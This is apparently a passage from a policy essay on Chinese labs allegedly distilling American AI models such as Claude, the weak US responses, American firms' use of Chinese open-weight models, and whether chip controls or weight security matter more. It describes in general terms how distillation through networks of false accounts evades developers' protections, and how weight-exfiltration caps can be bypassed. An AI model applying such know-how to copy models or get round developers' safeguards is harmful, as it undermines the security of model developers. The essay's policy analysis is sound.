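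The accused companies have said very little. None of the three companies Anthropic accused had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, Alibaba gave Reuters no immediate comment, and Moonshot had not responded to Kratsios by the day after he spoke. China's Commerce Ministry defended them, saying that the charges lacked "any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard because many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.

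Fortune (2026) also raises the question of double standards, mentioning Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The settlement may make foreign governments less willing to treat distillation as theft, though it does not make the allegations less likely to be true.

The evidence is stronger for some allegations than for others. Anthropic traced accounts through network addresses, payment methods and other records, and says other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. It has published totals and descriptions but not the records, so outsiders cannot check those figures and descriptions.

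The timing weakens the claim about Fable and Kimi K3. Fable came out only days before the June order, stayed offline until 1 July, and was then available for about two weeks before Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could hardly have built K3 on Fable's answers in that time. But it could have used them in the last stage of training, as MiniMax's quick switch suggests, or used answers from older Claude models over a longer period. The Insider reports an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that Moonshot trained K3 on answers it collected from Claude, but a model can also pick up the name from the many Claude answers that people have posted online.

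Soviet engineers needed years to copy a Western chip, but distillation can take weeks. It also works on a product that the developer sells to the public, so enforcing an export control would require screening customers, which companies already try to do.

The US government has hesitated to punish the companies it accuses. *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, but that by June 2026 the administration had held off on this and more than 100 other listings to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A listing would have made it harder for DeepSeek to buy American goods and software, but it would not have stopped anyone from using false accounts.

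### Chinese models in American companies

CoCom's members controlled what they sold to the Soviet bloc and had little need to worry about what they bought from it, because Western companies had almost no use for Soviet computers or software. American companies now use Chinese models widely. On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation into why they do.

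Lawmakers examined three companies, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support. DoorDash has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main proprietary model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Anthropic is right about Moonshot, some of the ability Anysphere obtained from China may have originally come from an American model.

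Price is a large part of the appeal of Chinese open-weight models. American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones for the same amount of text, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). Companies can also retrain an open-weight model on their own data. In August, 60 per cent of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

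That figure is a poor measure of the whole market. It leaves out companies that run downloaded models on their own servers, so the chairmen think such data could greatly understate Chinese models' popularity. But it also leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Developers who use OpenRouter are also presumably more willing than most to shop around.

The chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also object to American data-labelling companies selling training data to Chinese developers, which transfers know-how that controls on chips or weights would not cover. Uren finds their account of the security risks vague, since any model may have flaws that tests do not detect. He also notes that DoorDash already treats its models' outputs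 as untrusted. He is more persuaded by their proposal to build up American open-weight models. The committees had hinted at this in July, when they told DoorDash that federal policy should strengthen American alternatives as well as scrutinise Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee).

American companies' reliance on Chinese models gives Beijing less leverage than their reliance on Chinese magnets does. A carmaker needs new magnets every week, but a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if China stops publishing new ones. But reliance on Chinese models does create opposition to tougher American policy. Nearly 200 American startups urged the government not to cut off their access to Chinese open-weight models, and China's Commerce Ministry pointed this out.

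The two aims are also in tension. An American developer that published a model good enough to win customers back from Moonshot or Alibaba would also be giving it to every laboratory in China.

### Whether hardware controls still matter

Some critics think these developments have undermined controls on chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow China's progress, both because of smuggling and because the policy is out of date, resting on a "hardware-centric approach to AI capabilities that the technology has since outgrown".

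Distillation lends this view some support, but Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion from it. It argues that Chinese advances do not prove that controls have failed, because they depend partly on American models, and that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. The training may not require many of them, however. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, the total would be 26 billion. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use, so a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time would need about 1.6 × 10²² operations to learn from all the answers once. A hundred H100 chips could do that in about five days.

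Learning from the answers therefore takes little computing, and chip controls will not prevent it. But a developer first needs a capable model to train on them, and building one can take thousands of times as much computing. So can the long rounds of trial and error in which a model practises tasks and is graded. Distillation makes catching up cheaper, but developers still need chips for these other steps.

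Running a model takes chips too. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so at one byte per weight, Kimi K3's weights alone would fill 20 of them. Serving millions of customers takes many such groups. Moonshot still seems to need good chips. A few days after launching K3, it had to stop accepting new users because it lacked computing power, according to The Insider. If Kratsios is right about the GB300 servers, the company also went to some trouble to get restricted hardware.

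A weapons laboratory that has obtained a few dozen chips is in a different position, because it can run a published model for its own staff. Chatham House is largely right about this kind of use.

The strongest models, however, remain private. The Insider reported that K3 beat several leading American models on tests of coding and other skills but still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A published or distilled model also reflects only what was possible when its developer made it. If American developers keep improving their models without releasing the weights, a Chinese company that relies on imitation has to keep imitating the newer models.

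This advantage depends on preventing theft, and the developers' own security probably matters more for that than export law. A company can keep its weights on a few machines, limit which employees can reach them, and cap the speed at which data can leave. A fast link can carry a terabyte in 13 minutes, but with a cap of 10 megabits a second the same transfer would take more than nine days, which gives security staff a much better chance of noticing. A cap does not stop an employee from walking out with a disk, nor does it stop distillation, because answers to customers take up very little space.

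Only a few companies, most of them American, hold the most valuable weights, so they can do much of this work without a committee like CoCom. In April 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began using an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about attempts to copy their models. They can warn one another about a network of false accounts faster than a committee of governments could list it, but resellers can move to any developer or cloud company that checks its customers less carefully.
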